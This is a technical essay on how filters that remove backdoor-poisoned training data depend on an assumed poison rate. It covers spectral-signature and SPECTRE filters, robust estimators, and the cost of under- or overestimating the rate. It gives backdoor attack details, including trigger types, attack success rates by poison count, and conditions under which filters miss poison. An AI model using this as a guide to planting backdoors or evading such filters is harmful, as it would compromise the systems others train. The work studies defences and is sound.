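# Estimating the unknown poison rate for filters that remove poisoned training data

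## Poisoned training data and what the poison rate measures

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through the examples it learns from. Developers gather training data from many sources, usually too much to check by hand, and an attacker who controls one source can add their own examples. Some attackers only want the model to perform badly. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker wants the model to work normally unless an input contains a particular mark, called the trigger, and then to give an answer the attacker has chosen. One family of defences, called filters here, tries to find and delete the planted examples before the final training run. Most filters need the defender to specify what share of the data is poison, which the defender has no obvious way of knowing.

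The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats, deer and trucks, with 5,000 training images in each. The attacker takes some pictures of trucks, sets the same pixel in each to the same colour, labels the pictures "deer" and adds them to the training set. A network trained on the mixture learns to recognise deer from the 5,000 real examples, but it also learns to associate the pixel with the label "deer". *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of this attack with 250 altered trucks. The network still classified 92% of ordinary test images correctly, but it labelled 89% of test images with the pixel as deer, a proportion called the attack success rate. "Deer" is the target class, the label that the attacker wants images with the pixel to receive, and so the class that contains the poisoned training images.

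*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) set out the assumptions behind such experiments. The attacker can see the training data and knows the network's architecture and training method, but someone else does the training. The attack must leave accuracy on clean inputs intact, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal it. A person who looked at a truck labelled "deer" would notice the error. Label-consistent attacks avoid this by keeping every label correct. The attacker takes real images of deer, distorts them so that they are harder to recognise, and stamps a small pattern in the corners. The network still comes to rely on the pattern.

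### From scores to a cutoff

The filters discussed here work on a network's internal activations. Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the list from one of the later layers serves as the image's representation. In Hayase and colleagues' experiments, this list had 4,096 entries. Tran and colleagues also tried their filter directly on the images, but the signal was too weak to detect. They argue that the trigger alone is enough to predict the label, so training amplifies the trigger's signal, and by the later layers the representations of poisoned images lie far from those of clean images with the same label.

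The defender first trains a network on the suspect data, poison included. Then, one class at a time, the defender computes an outlier score for each example, which measures how far the example's representation lies from the bulk of the class. The spectral-signature filter of Tran and colleagues and SPECTRE both do this, but with different scores. Finally, the defender deletes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new network from scratch on the rest.

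A filter can work well without removing every poisoned example. In one run by Tran and colleagues, the filter missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images in the "bird" class. After retraining, the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% that resulted from ordinary error in a network trained on clean data.

However, the scores only rank the examples. Every class has a highest-scoring example, even a class with no poison, and the ranking does not show where the poison ends. To set a cutoff, Tran and colleagues had the defender supply an upper bound on the amount of poison and deleted one and a half times that amount. The poison rate ε is the actual share of poison in the class, the assumed rate β is the value the defender gives the filter, and the removal budget is the number of examples the filter deletes.

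### Two models of contamination

The theory behind these filters comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that survive bad data. Its classic model, due to the statistician Peter Huber in 1964, treats the observed data as draws from a mixture:

F = (1−ε)D + εW

Here D is the distribution of clean data and W is any distribution the adversary chooses. Each data point comes from D with probability 1−ε and from W with probability ε. In the deer example, D describes the representations of real deer, W describes those of the altered trucks, and F describes what the defender sees under the label "deer". Because the filter handles one class at a time, the ε in the formula is a share of that class. It is also a probability, so the number of poisons can vary. If a class of 5,500 images were drawn this way with ε at one eleventh, the number of poisons would average 500 and typically vary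 by about 20 in either direction.

*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes Huber's adversary as one that cannot see the clean points and can only add to them. The survey concentrates on the strong contamination model, in which the adversary is more powerful. After n clean points are drawn, the adversary inspects all of them and replaces up to εn with arbitrary points. It can therefore fit the poison to the particular sample. It can also delete clean points whose absence helps it, for instance by thinning out one side of the class to move its centre.

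Real backdoor attacks fall somewhere between the two models. The truck attack adds images to the deer class and leaves the existing deer images unchanged, as in Huber's model, but the attacker has seen the training data, which Huber's model rules out. An attacker who overwrites real deer images with distorted ones is replacing points, which only the strong model allows. How much these extra powers help an adversary is still an open question, according to *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024). A guarantee proved for Huber's model may therefore not cover every attack a defender faces.

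Both models are useful only when ε is below one half. Suppose that 60% of a class comes from W and 40% from D. The same data would arise if W were the clean distribution and D the contamination, at a rate of 40%. Nothing in the data distinguishes the two cases, because "clean" in these models means only "what most of the points are". As a consequence, Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022) state in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, no algorithm can accurately estimate any parameter when more than half the data is corrupt. The median of a list of numbers has the same limit. It stays within the range of the good values until bad values make up half the list, whereas a single bad value can shift the average by any amount.

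One half is the upper limit on the poison rate, but proofs tend to assume a lower one. The guarantee Kamath gives for the median assumes a rate below one third, and the one for the median's best-known generalisation to many dimensions assumes a rate below one quarter. The finite-sample version of the theorem by Tran and colleagues also requires ε below one quarter.

The ceiling applies to methods that judge an example by comparing it with the others. *GradSentry* (2026) tested filters on language-model fine-tuning data that was up to 90% poison. Once most of the data was poisoned, the F1 scores of two clustering-based filters fell to 50% or less (F1 combines the share of poisoned examples that a filter flags with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned). The paper's own method averaged 98.8%. It scores each example by the gradient that example produces on its own, which is the change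 it would make to the model's parameters, so the method doesn't need a clean majority. It does need the gradients of poisoned examples to keep the pattern it looks for.

### Three numbers with one name

In the literature, "poison rate" (also written "poisoning rate" or ε) can mean any of three quantities. Let p be the number of poisoned examples, c the number of clean examples with the target label, and N the total number of training examples across all labels.

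- The poison-to-clean ratio is p/c.
- The poison rate of the class is p/(p+c). This is the ε of the mixture formula.
- The dataset poison rate is p/N.

A ratio r corresponds to a class rate of r/(1+r). Multiplying a dataset rate by N/(p+c), the size of the dataset divided by the size of the target class, gives the class rate. The figures below are for an attacker who adds poison to one class of CIFAR-10 and leaves the 50,000 clean images in place.

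| Poisons added | Poison-to-clean ratio | Poison rate of the class | Dataset poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 0.25% |
| 250 | 5% | 4.8% | 0.50% |
| 500 | 10% | 9.1% | 0.99% |
| 2,500 | 50% | 33.3% | 4.8% |

The ratio and the class rate are nearly equal when there is little poison, and they differ more as the amount of poison increases. The class rate's limit of one half corresponds to a ratio of 100%, but a ratio can exceed 100%.

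Hayase and colleagues define ε as the ratio. Tran and colleagues use ε for three quantities: a number of examples in their algorithm, a mixture weight in their theorem, and a percentage in their results, where 250 poisons beside 5,000 clean images count as 5%. *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) and *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) both divide by the size of the whole dataset. In Zhang and colleagues' paper, the attacker also replaces images instead of adding them, so the total stays at 50,000 and the standard setting of 5% means 2,500 poisons, ten times as many as Tran and colleagues' 5% on the same images.

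Label-consistent attacks make the confusion worse because all the poison comes from the target class. At 5% of CIFAR-10, the attacker overwrites 2,500 of the 5,000 deer images, so the class rate is 50%, which is the theoretical limit. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) switches its definition partway through, from a share of the dataset to a share of the target class for these attacks, and so lists two of them at a rate of 0.5. On CIFAR-10, that 0.5 is the same amount of poison as 5% by Zhang and colleagues' definition.

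Mixing up these rates changes how many images a filter deletes. Suppose the deer class has 500 poisons among 5,500 images, and the filter deletes 1.5 times the assumed rate multiplied by the class size. At the correct class rate of 9.1%, it deletes 750 images. If a defender enters the ratio of 10% by mistake, it deletes 825, including at most 75 more clean images. If the defender enters the dataset rate of 0.99%, it deletes only 82. Even if all 82 were poison, 418 poisoned truck images would stay in the training set, and 250 were enough for the attack to succeed. Conversely, a defender who mistakes 9.1% for the dataset rate will expect about 4,600 poisons and set the filter to delete nearly 6,900 images, more than the class contains.

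If the classes are about equal in size, the rate is off by a factor of roughly the number of classes. That is tenfold for CIFAR-10 (a little less here, because the poison enlarges the target class) and a hundredfold for a dataset with a hundred classes. The problem doesn't arise when the data have no classes. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) treat the rate as a share of the entire dataset, which is reasonable for their task of summarizing computer code because they rank all the examples in one pool. Applying their figures to a filter that works class by class would be a serious mistake.

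### Who supplies the number

Evaluations have often avoided this difficulty by using the true poison rate to set how much the filter deletes. In every comparison of defences that Hayase and colleagues ran, each filter deleted one and a half times the true number of poisons, and a rival method based on clustering also used an oracle to choose which cluster to delete from. Le and colleagues found that later work on code models commonly used the same multiple of the true rate, and objected that a real defender is unlikely to know that rate. They fixed the deleted share at 10% or 15% instead. But they picked 15% because it was about one and a half times the highest rate in their tests, and in a further experiment on a newer model they chose the filter's settings on the assumption that the defender knew the rate.

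Theorists often make the same assumption, with better reason. Kamath treats the contaminated fraction as known for simplicity, and says that knowing it usually doesn't matter much. He is estimating quantities such as a mean, where a small error in the fraction leads to a small error in the estimate. A filter, however, has to select the particular examples to remove.

More recent work has begun to test filters that are not given the poison rate. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for training data that combine several kinds of input, such as images and text, sets the amount to delete by its own rule. Its tests include data with no poison and a comparison with an oracle cutoff, which deletes exactly the true share from the top of a ranking. Under one attack that poisoned half the data, the oracle cutoff removed 50.8% of the poisons, about as many as deleting half the data at random would. The filter's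 own rule deleted the same amount of data and removed 92.1% of the poisons. Under a different attack that poisoned 20% of the data, the filter removed only 3.4% of the poisons and left the attack success rate at 90%, while the oracle cutoff reduced it to 0.01%. Knowing the true rate can therefore make a decisive difference, but it helps very little when the ranking is bad.

A defender without an oracle has to work out whether a class contains any poison, how much it contains, and how many examples to delete. The estimated number of poisons doesn't by itself determine how many to delete. Clean examples can also score high, which is a reason to delete more than the estimate, while the 57 poisoned birds that did no harm suggest that a filter can sometimes leave a few poisons behind without harm.

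## Where the poison rate enters a filter

The spectral-signature filter uses the defender's estimate of the poison rate once, to set how many examples to delete. SPECTRE uses it in most of its steps, including those that produce the outlier scores. A wrong estimate can therefore change which examples SPECTRE scores as outliers, as well as how many it deletes.

### A count to delete

In the filter of Tran and colleagues, the defender's number is an upper bound on the count of poisoned examples, such as 500. The filter takes the representations from the first network and goes through the classes one at a time:

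1. Average the representations of the class and subtract the average from each one.
2. Find the direction v along which the centred representations vary most. In matrix terms, v is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centred representations.
3. Project each centred representation onto v and square the result. This is the outlier score.
4. Delete the examples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the defender's number.

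The filter uses the poison rate only in its last step, to set the cutoff for removal. The scores do not depend on the rate, so a defender can rank the examples in a class once and then try several cutoffs. If the assumed rate is too low, the filter misses poisoned examples lower in the ranking, and if it is too high, the filter removes clean examples.

The procedure doesn't check whether a class contains poison, so it deletes the same number of examples from every class. With a bound of 500, it removes 750 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes. That is 7,500 of the 50,500 images, and at least 7,000 of those removed are clean. Raising the bound by 100 removes another 1,500 images.

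### How far the poison must lie from the clean data

A correct count is useful only if the poison is near the top of the ranking. Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which it is. In this theorem ε is the true share of poison in the mixture, whatever the defender believes. Let μ_D and μ_W be the means of the clean and poisoned representations, and suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. The condition is

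‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

If the condition holds, a threshold on the distance from the overall mean, measured along v, separates the groups. A fraction less than ε of the clean examples lies beyond the threshold, and a fraction less than ε of the poisoned examples lies short of it.

The proof starts from the covariance of the mixture. With Δ = μ_D − μ_W, it is

Σ_F = (1−ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last term is the extra variance that comes from the two groups having different means. Along the line between the means it contributes ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖², while the other two terms contribute at most σ² in any direction. Since v is the direction of greatest variance, the variance along v is at least as large as the variance along that line. When Δ is large, v must therefore point mostly along Δ. Under the stated condition, the two means are at least 2σ/√ε apart along v. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most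 a share ε of either group lies more than σ/√ε from its own mean along any line, which limits how much the groups overlap.

When Tran and colleagues added poisoned images of cars to the cat class, most of the new variance lay in one direction. The largest singular value rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031.

The required distance grows as the poison becomes rarer, from 7.7σ at ε = 0.1 to 24.5σ at ε = 0.01. A finite-sample version of the theorem replaces the 6 with a 10, which raises these distances to 10σ and 31.6σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a filter may succeed at shorter distances. Tran and colleagues call the constants somewhat arbitrary, but the dependence on 1/√ε is not, because a small group of poisons adds little variance unless it lies far away.

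Hayase and colleagues saw the filter fail in this way, even though they always gave it the correct count. It caught 471 poisoned truck images when the deer class contained 500, 103 when it contained 250, and none when it contained 125. In the last case it deleted only real deer images, and the attack success rate after retraining was 83%, compared with 63% with no defence. They attribute the failure to clean images often varying more in other directions than towards the poison, so that v follows the clean variation and misses the poison.

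### The factor of 1.5

Tran and colleagues do not derive the factor of 1.5 in the removal step, but it works as a safety margin. With a perfect ranking, the filter would delete all the poison even if the defender's assumed poison rate were as low as two thirds of the true rate.

The margin also allows for clean examples that rank above poisons. In a class of 5,000 clean images and 500 poisons, the separation guarantee permits up to 454 clean images beyond the threshold. If all of them ranked above the poisons, deleting 500 images would remove only 46 poisons, and deleting 750 would remove 296. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that deleting 1.5 times the number of poisons is enough to remove them all. In practice, the ranking was much better than this worst case. With 500 poisons, the filter never left more than seven in the class on Tran and colleagues' main network.

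Hayase and colleagues kept the factor for SPECTRE and checked how much it mattered on three pixel attacks. They plotted the share of poison removed against the number of examples deleted, up to twice the number of poisons. Once they had deleted as many examples as there were poisons, deleting more made little difference. This is good evidence that the exact factor is unimportant when the ranking is good. It is weak evidence about the effect of a wrong poison rate, because SPECTRE also uses the rate to produce the ranking.

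### Why SPECTRE needs a rate before it can score

SPECTRE tries to correct the misdirected v by whitening the data, which means rescaling it so that the clean examples vary equally in all directions. Larger variation among the clean examples then no longer hides a direction in which the poison stands out. Whitening requires the mean and covariance of the clean examples, but the defender has only the mixture of clean and poisoned data. SPECTRE therefore estimates them with a method from robust statistics that needs an assumed poison rate.

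The published pseudocode writes ε for this input, but the value that enters the calculation is the defender's β. For one class, the steps are:

1. Project the representations onto their top k singular directions.
2. Estimate the clean mean and covariance robustly, using β.
3. Whiten all the examples with these estimates.
4. Compute a quantum entropy (QUE) score for each example.
5. Delete the 1.5βn examples with the highest scores.

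The QUE score is a weighted average of an example's squared projections onto all k directions that gives more weight to directions in which the whitened data still vary a lot. A parameter α controls how uneven the weights are. At α = 0, the score is the squared length of the whitened vector divided by k, and as α grows, it approaches the squared projection onto the top direction alone. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4 throughout. The formula contains no poison rate, but its inputs depend on the estimates from step 2, which depend on β.

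Tests with parts of the method switched off show how much it depends on those estimates. Against 250 poisons with a one-pixel trigger, the full method removed 249. It removed 203 when the ordinary covariance replaced the robust one, and 131 without whitening. When the trigger was a faint periodic pattern, the three versions removed 248, 105 and 2 poisons, respectively. The ordinary covariance includes the variance that the poison itself creates, so whitening with it shrinks the direction that should stand out. A value of β that left much poison in the robust estimate would have a similar effect.

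The true poison rate, ε, also determines how much data the estimate needs. SPECTRE takes its estimator from *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017), which proves that it is accurate for Gaussian data given about d²/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of dimensions. For representations with 4,096 entries and ε = 0.1, that is about 1.7 billion examples, but a CIFAR-10 class has only about 5,000. This is why SPECTRE first reduces the data to k dimensions. Even with k = 20, the formula gives 40,000 examples at ε = 0.1 and four million at ε = 0.01. Both are more than a CIFAR-10 class contains, so the evidence that SPECTRE works on real classes comes from its experiments rather than the theorem.

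### Stopping rules and cutoffs

The robust estimator is itself a filter that runs in passes. In each pass, it looks for a direction in which the data vary more than clean data should. If the excess is small enough, it stops and returns its estimate. Otherwise, it drops the points that lie too far out in that direction and runs another pass on the rest. These deletions are temporary, since SPECTRE later scores every example in the class. The assumed poison rate helps set both how much excess variation the filter accepts and how far out a point must lie to be dropped.

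The estimator first estimates the covariance without needing to know the mean. It pairs the examples and subtracts one member of each pair from the other, so the differences average zero for clean data. Pairing raises the contaminated fraction, so at a class rate of 9.1%, about 17% of the pairs contain at least one poison, yet the pseudocode passes on the same β. The unspecified constants in the theory can absorb a factor of two, but an implementer has to choose their values.

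The covariance filter then searches for the quadratic function of the data (a sum of squares and products of coordinates) whose variance most exceeds what Gaussian data would give. It stops if the ratio of that variance to the Gaussian value is at most 1 + Cβ log²(1/β), where C is a constant. Otherwise, it looks for a distance T from the function's median, with T at least 10 log(1/β), and drops the points beyond it if they make up more than a 3β/(T² log² T) share of the data.

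To estimate the mean, the estimator next rescales the data with its new covariance, so that clean data should have a covariance close to the identity matrix, and measures the largest departure from the identity, λ*. It stops if λ* ≤ O(β log(1/β)), a rule that comes from *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016), by the same six researchers. If λ* is larger, the filter searches along the direction of greatest departure for a distance T + δ beyond which the share of points exceeds a limit. The slack term δ = 3√(βλ*) allows for the poison having shifted the mean. The limit is the sum of a Gaussian-type tail, 8exp(−T²/2ν), where ν describes the spread of the clean data, and an allowance roughly proportional to β/T².

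The table shows how these quantities change when the rate falls from 10% to 1%. It leaves out unspecified constants, and every quantity except the sample requirement depends on the defender's β.

| Where SPECTRE uses the rate | At 10% | At 1% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance filter, tolerated excess: β log²(1/β) | 0.53 | 0.21 | 2.5 times smaller |
| Covariance filter, nearest cut: 10 log(1/β) | 23 | 46 | 2 times larger |
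| Mean filter, tolerated excess: β log(1/β) | 0.23 | 0.046 | 5 times smaller |
| Mean filter, slack when λ* = 1: 3√β | 0.95 | 0.30 | 3.2 times smaller |
| Examples needed when k = 20: k²/ε² | 40,000 | 4,000,000 | 100 times larger |
| Final removal from a class of 5,500: 1.5βn | 825 | 82 | 10 times smaller |

The number of points deleted in the final removal rises in proportion to β, while the tolerances and cutoffs change less. In the mean filter, a higher β raises the tolerance and moves the cutoff outwards, so the filter removes fewer points and may leave more poison in the estimate. An overestimate of β can therefore make SPECTRE remove too few points when it estimates the clean data and too many in the final removal. In the covariance filter, a higher β has mixed effects because it raises the tolerance but allows a closer cutoff.

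Working code may behave differently from the pseudocode. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that a naive implementation of the earlier algorithm removed no outliers in many realistic settings, because its cutoffs were set too cautiously. They now search for a cutoff at which one pass deletes a share of the data between β/2 and 3β/2. With this change, a higher β makes each pass delete more, the reverse of the mean filter's written rule. A defender therefore can't tell from the theory alone which way an error in β will push the estimate.

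If the assumed poison rate β is too low, the filter can also fail to recognise clean data. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, report that Diakonikolas and colleagues' code stops deleting points when the largest variance in any direction is below 1 + 3β log(1/β), which is 1.69 at β = 0.1. But a finite sample of clean data varies more in some directions by chance. With 500 points in 500 dimensions, the largest variance is about 4 even when the true variance is 1 in every direction. In the paper's test at this size, with 10% of the data corrupted, the filter kept deleting until very few points were left. Its estimate of the mean was off by 13.5, compared with 2.5 for the plain average.

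SPECTRE works with fewer dimensions, which makes the problem milder, but a low β could bring it back. For example, if 5,500 clean points in 100 dimensions again have a true variance of 1 in every direction, the largest variance in the sample is about 1.29. A filter with β = 0.1 would stop at once, but with β = 0.01 the limit is 1.14, so it would start deleting clean points.

Anderson and Phillips corrected the limit by replacing it with (1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)², where n is the number of points and t sets a safety margin. This reduced the error to 1.07. The new limit depends on the sample size and does not include the poison rate.

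### Choosing the dimension and the target class

SPECTRE also needs a value for k, and no fixed value suits every attack. k had to be 55 or less against one label-consistent attack with 500 poisons, but at least 85 against a pixel attack with 31. In the worst case across Hayase and colleagues' tests, SPECTRE removed none of the poison with k fixed at 20 and 4% with k fixed at 100. With an automatic routine for choosing k, it removed at least 87%.

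The routine also needs β. For each candidate k, it runs SPECTRE with β and sets aside the 1.5βn examples that SPECTRE would delete. It computes the covariance of the remaining examples, uses it to whiten the whole class, and averages the QUE scores. If the examples set aside include the poison, the covariance describes clean data, so the poison scores very high and raises the average. The routine picks the k with the highest average.

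A wrong β distorts this comparison. If β is too low, some poison stays among the remaining examples, inflates the covariance in its own direction, and lowers the average even for the best k. If β is too high, the routine also sets aside the most spread-out clean examples, which makes the covariance too small and raises the average whether or not there is any poison. Either error could lead to a worse choice of k.

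To find the target class, SPECTRE runs the same routine on every class and picks the one with the highest average. With ten classes and 100 candidate values of k, that takes 1,000 runs, all with the same β. If an attack has one target, the other nine classes have a true poison rate of zero, so a β that is right for the target class is wrong for the rest. The method identified the right class in every test in which the attack worked reasonably well, but those tests used the true amount of poison.

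SPECTRE keeps much more clean data by removing images from only one class. For 500 poisons, it deletes 750 images, while the spectral-signature procedure deletes 7,500. But if SPECTRE picks the wrong class, all the poison stays in the training set.

### Hard and soft uses

The final removal is a hard use of the rate, because β fixes the number of deletions whatever the data look like. The tolerances in the robust estimator are soft uses, where β adjusts a test and the amount deleted depends on the result. Anderson and Phillips compared several estimators of a mean that use the assumed rate (which they write as τ) in ways that range from hard to soft.

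The coordinate-wise trimmed mean is the clearest example of a filter that removes a fixed share of the data. It sorts the values of each coordinate, drops a share β from each end, and averages the rest. At β = 0.2 it discards 40% of the values in every coordinate, even if the data are clean. A simplified version of an estimator by Lee and Valiant makes a rough estimate of the mean and then deletes the share β of points farthest from it.

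The eigenvalue filter with the new limit described above uses β only as slack when it decides which points lie too far out. An estimator based on QUE scores uses β to set how much it deletes, removing a share β/2 of the points in each round until the largest variance is below the limit. Deleting about a fifth of the data takes roughly two rounds at β = 0.2 and about twenty at β = 0.02, so a smaller β mostly makes the estimator slower.

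Projected gradient descent, which gives each point a weight instead of deleting it, falls in between. It looks for weights that make the largest variance small, with no weight above 1/((1−2β)n). At β = 0.1 the cap is 1.25/n, so the total weight must be spread over at least 80% of the points. If β is too low, the cap forces the method to keep some weight on the poison. If β is too high, the method is allowed to ignore more points but doesn't have to, so an overestimate need not do any harm.

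With 20% of the data corrupted, the two soft estimators gave nearly the same error for any assumed rate from 1% to 46%. This tolerance of a wrong rate favours soft uses, but it relies on a test that can recognise clean data. The tests in these estimators assume that clean data are roughly Gaussian, and embeddings from language models are not. On such embeddings, the QUE estimator kept deleting clean points, and its error rose well above that of the plain average. Anderson and Phillips had to add a rule that stops it once it has deleted more than a share 2β of the points. The rule restored its accuracy, but β again limited the total deleted, so the estimator got worse when β was too low.

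SPECTRE has the same difficulty. Its robust estimator uses β only loosely, but its final removal and the trial removals that choose k and the target class all use β to set how many examples to remove. A defender could replace those fixed counts with a test for leftover poison, but would need to know what the representations of a clean class look like. Hayase and colleagues found that clean representations can be heavy-tailed in some directions, so a test built for Gaussian data could mistake clean images for poison.

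## What a wrong rate costs

Suppose an attacker adds 125 poisoned truck images to the deer class of CIFAR-10. The training set now has 50,125 images, and 2.4% of the deer class is poisoned. The defender uses the spectral-signature filter, which deletes one and a half times the assumed number of poisons from each of the ten classes. Suppose also that the filter scores every poisoned truck higher than every real deer, so that any damage comes only from the assumed number.

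| Poisons assumed | Deleted per class | Deleted in total | Clean images deleted | Poisons left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 125 |
| 50 | 75 | 750 | 675 | 50 |
| 84 | 126 | 1,260 | 1,135 | 0 |
| 125 | 188 | 1,880 | 1,755 | 0 |
| 500 | 750 | 7,500 | 7,375 | 0 |

A defender who assumes 50 poisons leaves 50 poisoned images in the training set, and would leave more if the ranking were worse. A defender who assumes 500 removes all the poison, along with 15% of the clean data. Most of the clean images removed, 6,750 of them, come from the nine classes that contain no poison. A filter that deleted only from the deer class would remove 625 clean deer images, an eighth of the class.

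The counts of leftover poisons and lost images measure harm only indirectly. Leftover poisons matter if the retrained network still learns the trigger, and lost images matter if it gets worse at recognising ordinary inputs.

### Poisons left behind

Hayase and colleagues trained undefended networks with different numbers of poisons, which gives a rough idea of how many an attack needs. The table gives the success rates for three of their attacks. The label-consistent attack shown here adds small adversarial perturbations to real images of deer.

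| Poisons in the class | One pixel | Periodic pattern | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| 31 | 7.5% | 31.8% | 5.1% |
| 62 | 33.1% | 74.4% | 85.6% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 91.2% | 84.3% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 96.1% | 93.2% |
| 500 | 94.2% | 97.5% | 88.1% |

The 50 poisons that remain after the underestimate fall in the range where the success rate rises steeply. For the label-consistent attack, 31 poisons do almost nothing and 62 work as well as 125. A defender who removes 60% of the poison might therefore stop the attack or might hardly affect it.

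The table is only a rough guide to the effect of the poisoned images that survive the filter. Their representations look the most like those of clean images, so they may contribute less to the backdoor than a random sample of the poisoned images would.

Tran and colleagues' results fit this idea. In the run where 57 of 250 poisoned birds survived, the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. In another run, 24 of 250 poisons survived in the cat class, and the rate fell from 83.3% to 0.2%, against 0.1% for a network trained on clean data. But both attacks were fairly weak before filtering, short of the roughly 90% success rate that Tran and colleagues require to count a backdoor as captured. An attack that barely works with 250 poisons could easily fail with 57, so these runs don't show that 57 survivors are harmless in general.

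In other runs, Hayase and colleagues repeated a three-pixel attack with 500 poisons on different pairs of classes and filtered the data with SPECTRE. When the attacker had labelled aeroplanes as trucks, 126 poisons survived and the attack succeeded 57.6% of the time. With birds labelled as dogs, 125 survived and the attack succeeded 9.9% of the time. With frogs labelled as birds, 200 survived but the attack succeeded only 4.8% of the time. For any given attack, fewer surviving poisons are safer, but the number that is safe differs between attacks.

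The share of poison removed is an even worse guide, because it doesn't show how many poisoned examples remain. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) tested a filter for recordings of spoken commands. A few dozen poisoned recordings were enough to make the attack success rate jump, and 54 remained in ten trials that each removed 99% of the poison. The attack success rate varied between trials with a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points, while accuracy on clean recordings varied by only about 0.6 points, so the defender could not have used clean accuracy to identify the trials that had gone badly.

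### Clean examples lost

Deleting too much often has little effect on overall accuracy. With a bound of 500 poisons, the published algorithm of Tran and colleagues deletes 7,500 images. Their retrained networks still classified between 92.4% and 92.7% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 92.7% for a network trained on clean data.

A defender who greatly overestimates the poison rate may still delete only a small share of the data. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that an attacker can plant a backdoor in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, by poisoning 0.01% of its training data. A defender who deleted 1% of such a dataset would remove a hundred times as many examples as the attacker planted.

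Assuming a high poison rate can therefore seem a sensible precaution, at least for a large dataset, but presumably only up to a point. In one test of *TraceGuard*, a quarter of the data was poisoned and the filter deleted half of it all. The filter removed every poisoned example but also a third of the clean ones. Small or specialised datasets have fewer clean examples to spare.

Average accuracy also doesn't show which examples the filter deletes. An outlier filter removes the clean examples that look least like the rest of their class, which often belong to rare subgroups. Suppose 5% of a clean CIFAR-10 class, or 250 images, belong to an unusual subgroup that varies strongly along the direction the filter checks. A defender who assumes 500 poisons deletes 750 images from that class and could remove the whole subgroup. If the test set has the same proportions, losing the subgroup can lower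 the class's average accuracy by at most five percentage points, and accuracy over all ten classes by at most half a point.

Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues measured this kind of loss in *Like Oil and Water* (2025). One of their datasets, Waterbirds, contains 4,795 training images of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. The rarest group is water birds on land. They tested EPIC, a filter that repeatedly deletes training examples whose gradients are isolated from the others, and found that it deleted minority examples along with the poison. In one comparison, the lowest accuracy for any group was 41% with these deletions and 55% without them. The loss grew as the filter caught more poison, so a defender could not have both a low attack success rate and good accuracy for the minority.

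EPIC works with gradients, so the size of the loss may not carry over to filters that use representations. In a more relevant experiment from the same paper, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues ran GEORGE, a method meant to help minority groups, on poisoned Waterbirds data. GEORGE clusters a network's representations within each class and treats the smallest cluster as a minority that needs more weight in training. That cluster contained 98.5% of the poisons and 93.4% of the water birds on land, but only 12.5% of the images from the common groups. A filter that deleted such a cluster would remove nearly all of the poison and nearly all of the rarest group. No choice of rate would separate the two, because their representations cluster together.

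A theoretical argument suggests that better scores can't fully solve the problem. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) models each class as a mixture of subpopulations, many of them rare. Some rare subpopulations are merely atypical, and a network that learns their examples will do better on similar test inputs. Others are so rare that learning them is useless. When the training set contains only one example from a subpopulation, there is no way to tell from the data which kind it is. A learner that ignores all such examples, or a filter that deletes them, therefore loses the useful ones too.

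The pattern also appears in filters with other purposes. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tested a filter that deletes examples to protect privacy, using coloured images of digits with a majority and a minority group in each class. The filter removed minority examples more often and lowered accuracy more for the minority groups. The paper argues that this bias is nearly unavoidable, because networks memorise unusual examples more than common ones and a privacy filter has to target what the network memorises.

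Varied classes don't always cause trouble. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class called "pets", added poisoned cars to it, and ran the spectral-signature filter. It removed every poisoned car in all eight runs, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed. But cats and dogs were equally common in that class, so the test doesn't show what happens to a small group.

Even a filter that needs no assumed rate can discard clean examples. With no poison present, *GradSentry* discarded 2.8% of them on average and 10.6% on the hardest dataset.

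### Errors inside the estimator

When a filter uses the assumed rate to estimate what clean data look like, a wrong value can also damage the estimate. Jain and colleagues describe the theoretical trade-off. For the mean of Gaussian data with known covariance, standard robust algorithms guarantee an error of at most a constant times

β√log(1/β)

provided that β is at least the true rate and there are enough data. The bound depends on the assumed rate, so a defender who overestimates gets a weaker guarantee even when the data are nearly clean. If β is below the true rate, there is no guarantee and the error can be arbitrarily large.

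In the deer example, the true count of 125 poisons corresponds to a rate of 2.4%, and the formula gives 0.047, leaving out the unknown constant. Assuming 500 poisons raises β to 9.8% and the value to 0.149, about 3.2 times larger. Assuming 50 gives a better-looking 0.021, but the guarantee no longer applies because its condition fails. In theory, it is therefore better to overestimate the rate, since this weakens the guarantee only gradually, than to underestimate it and lose the guarantee.

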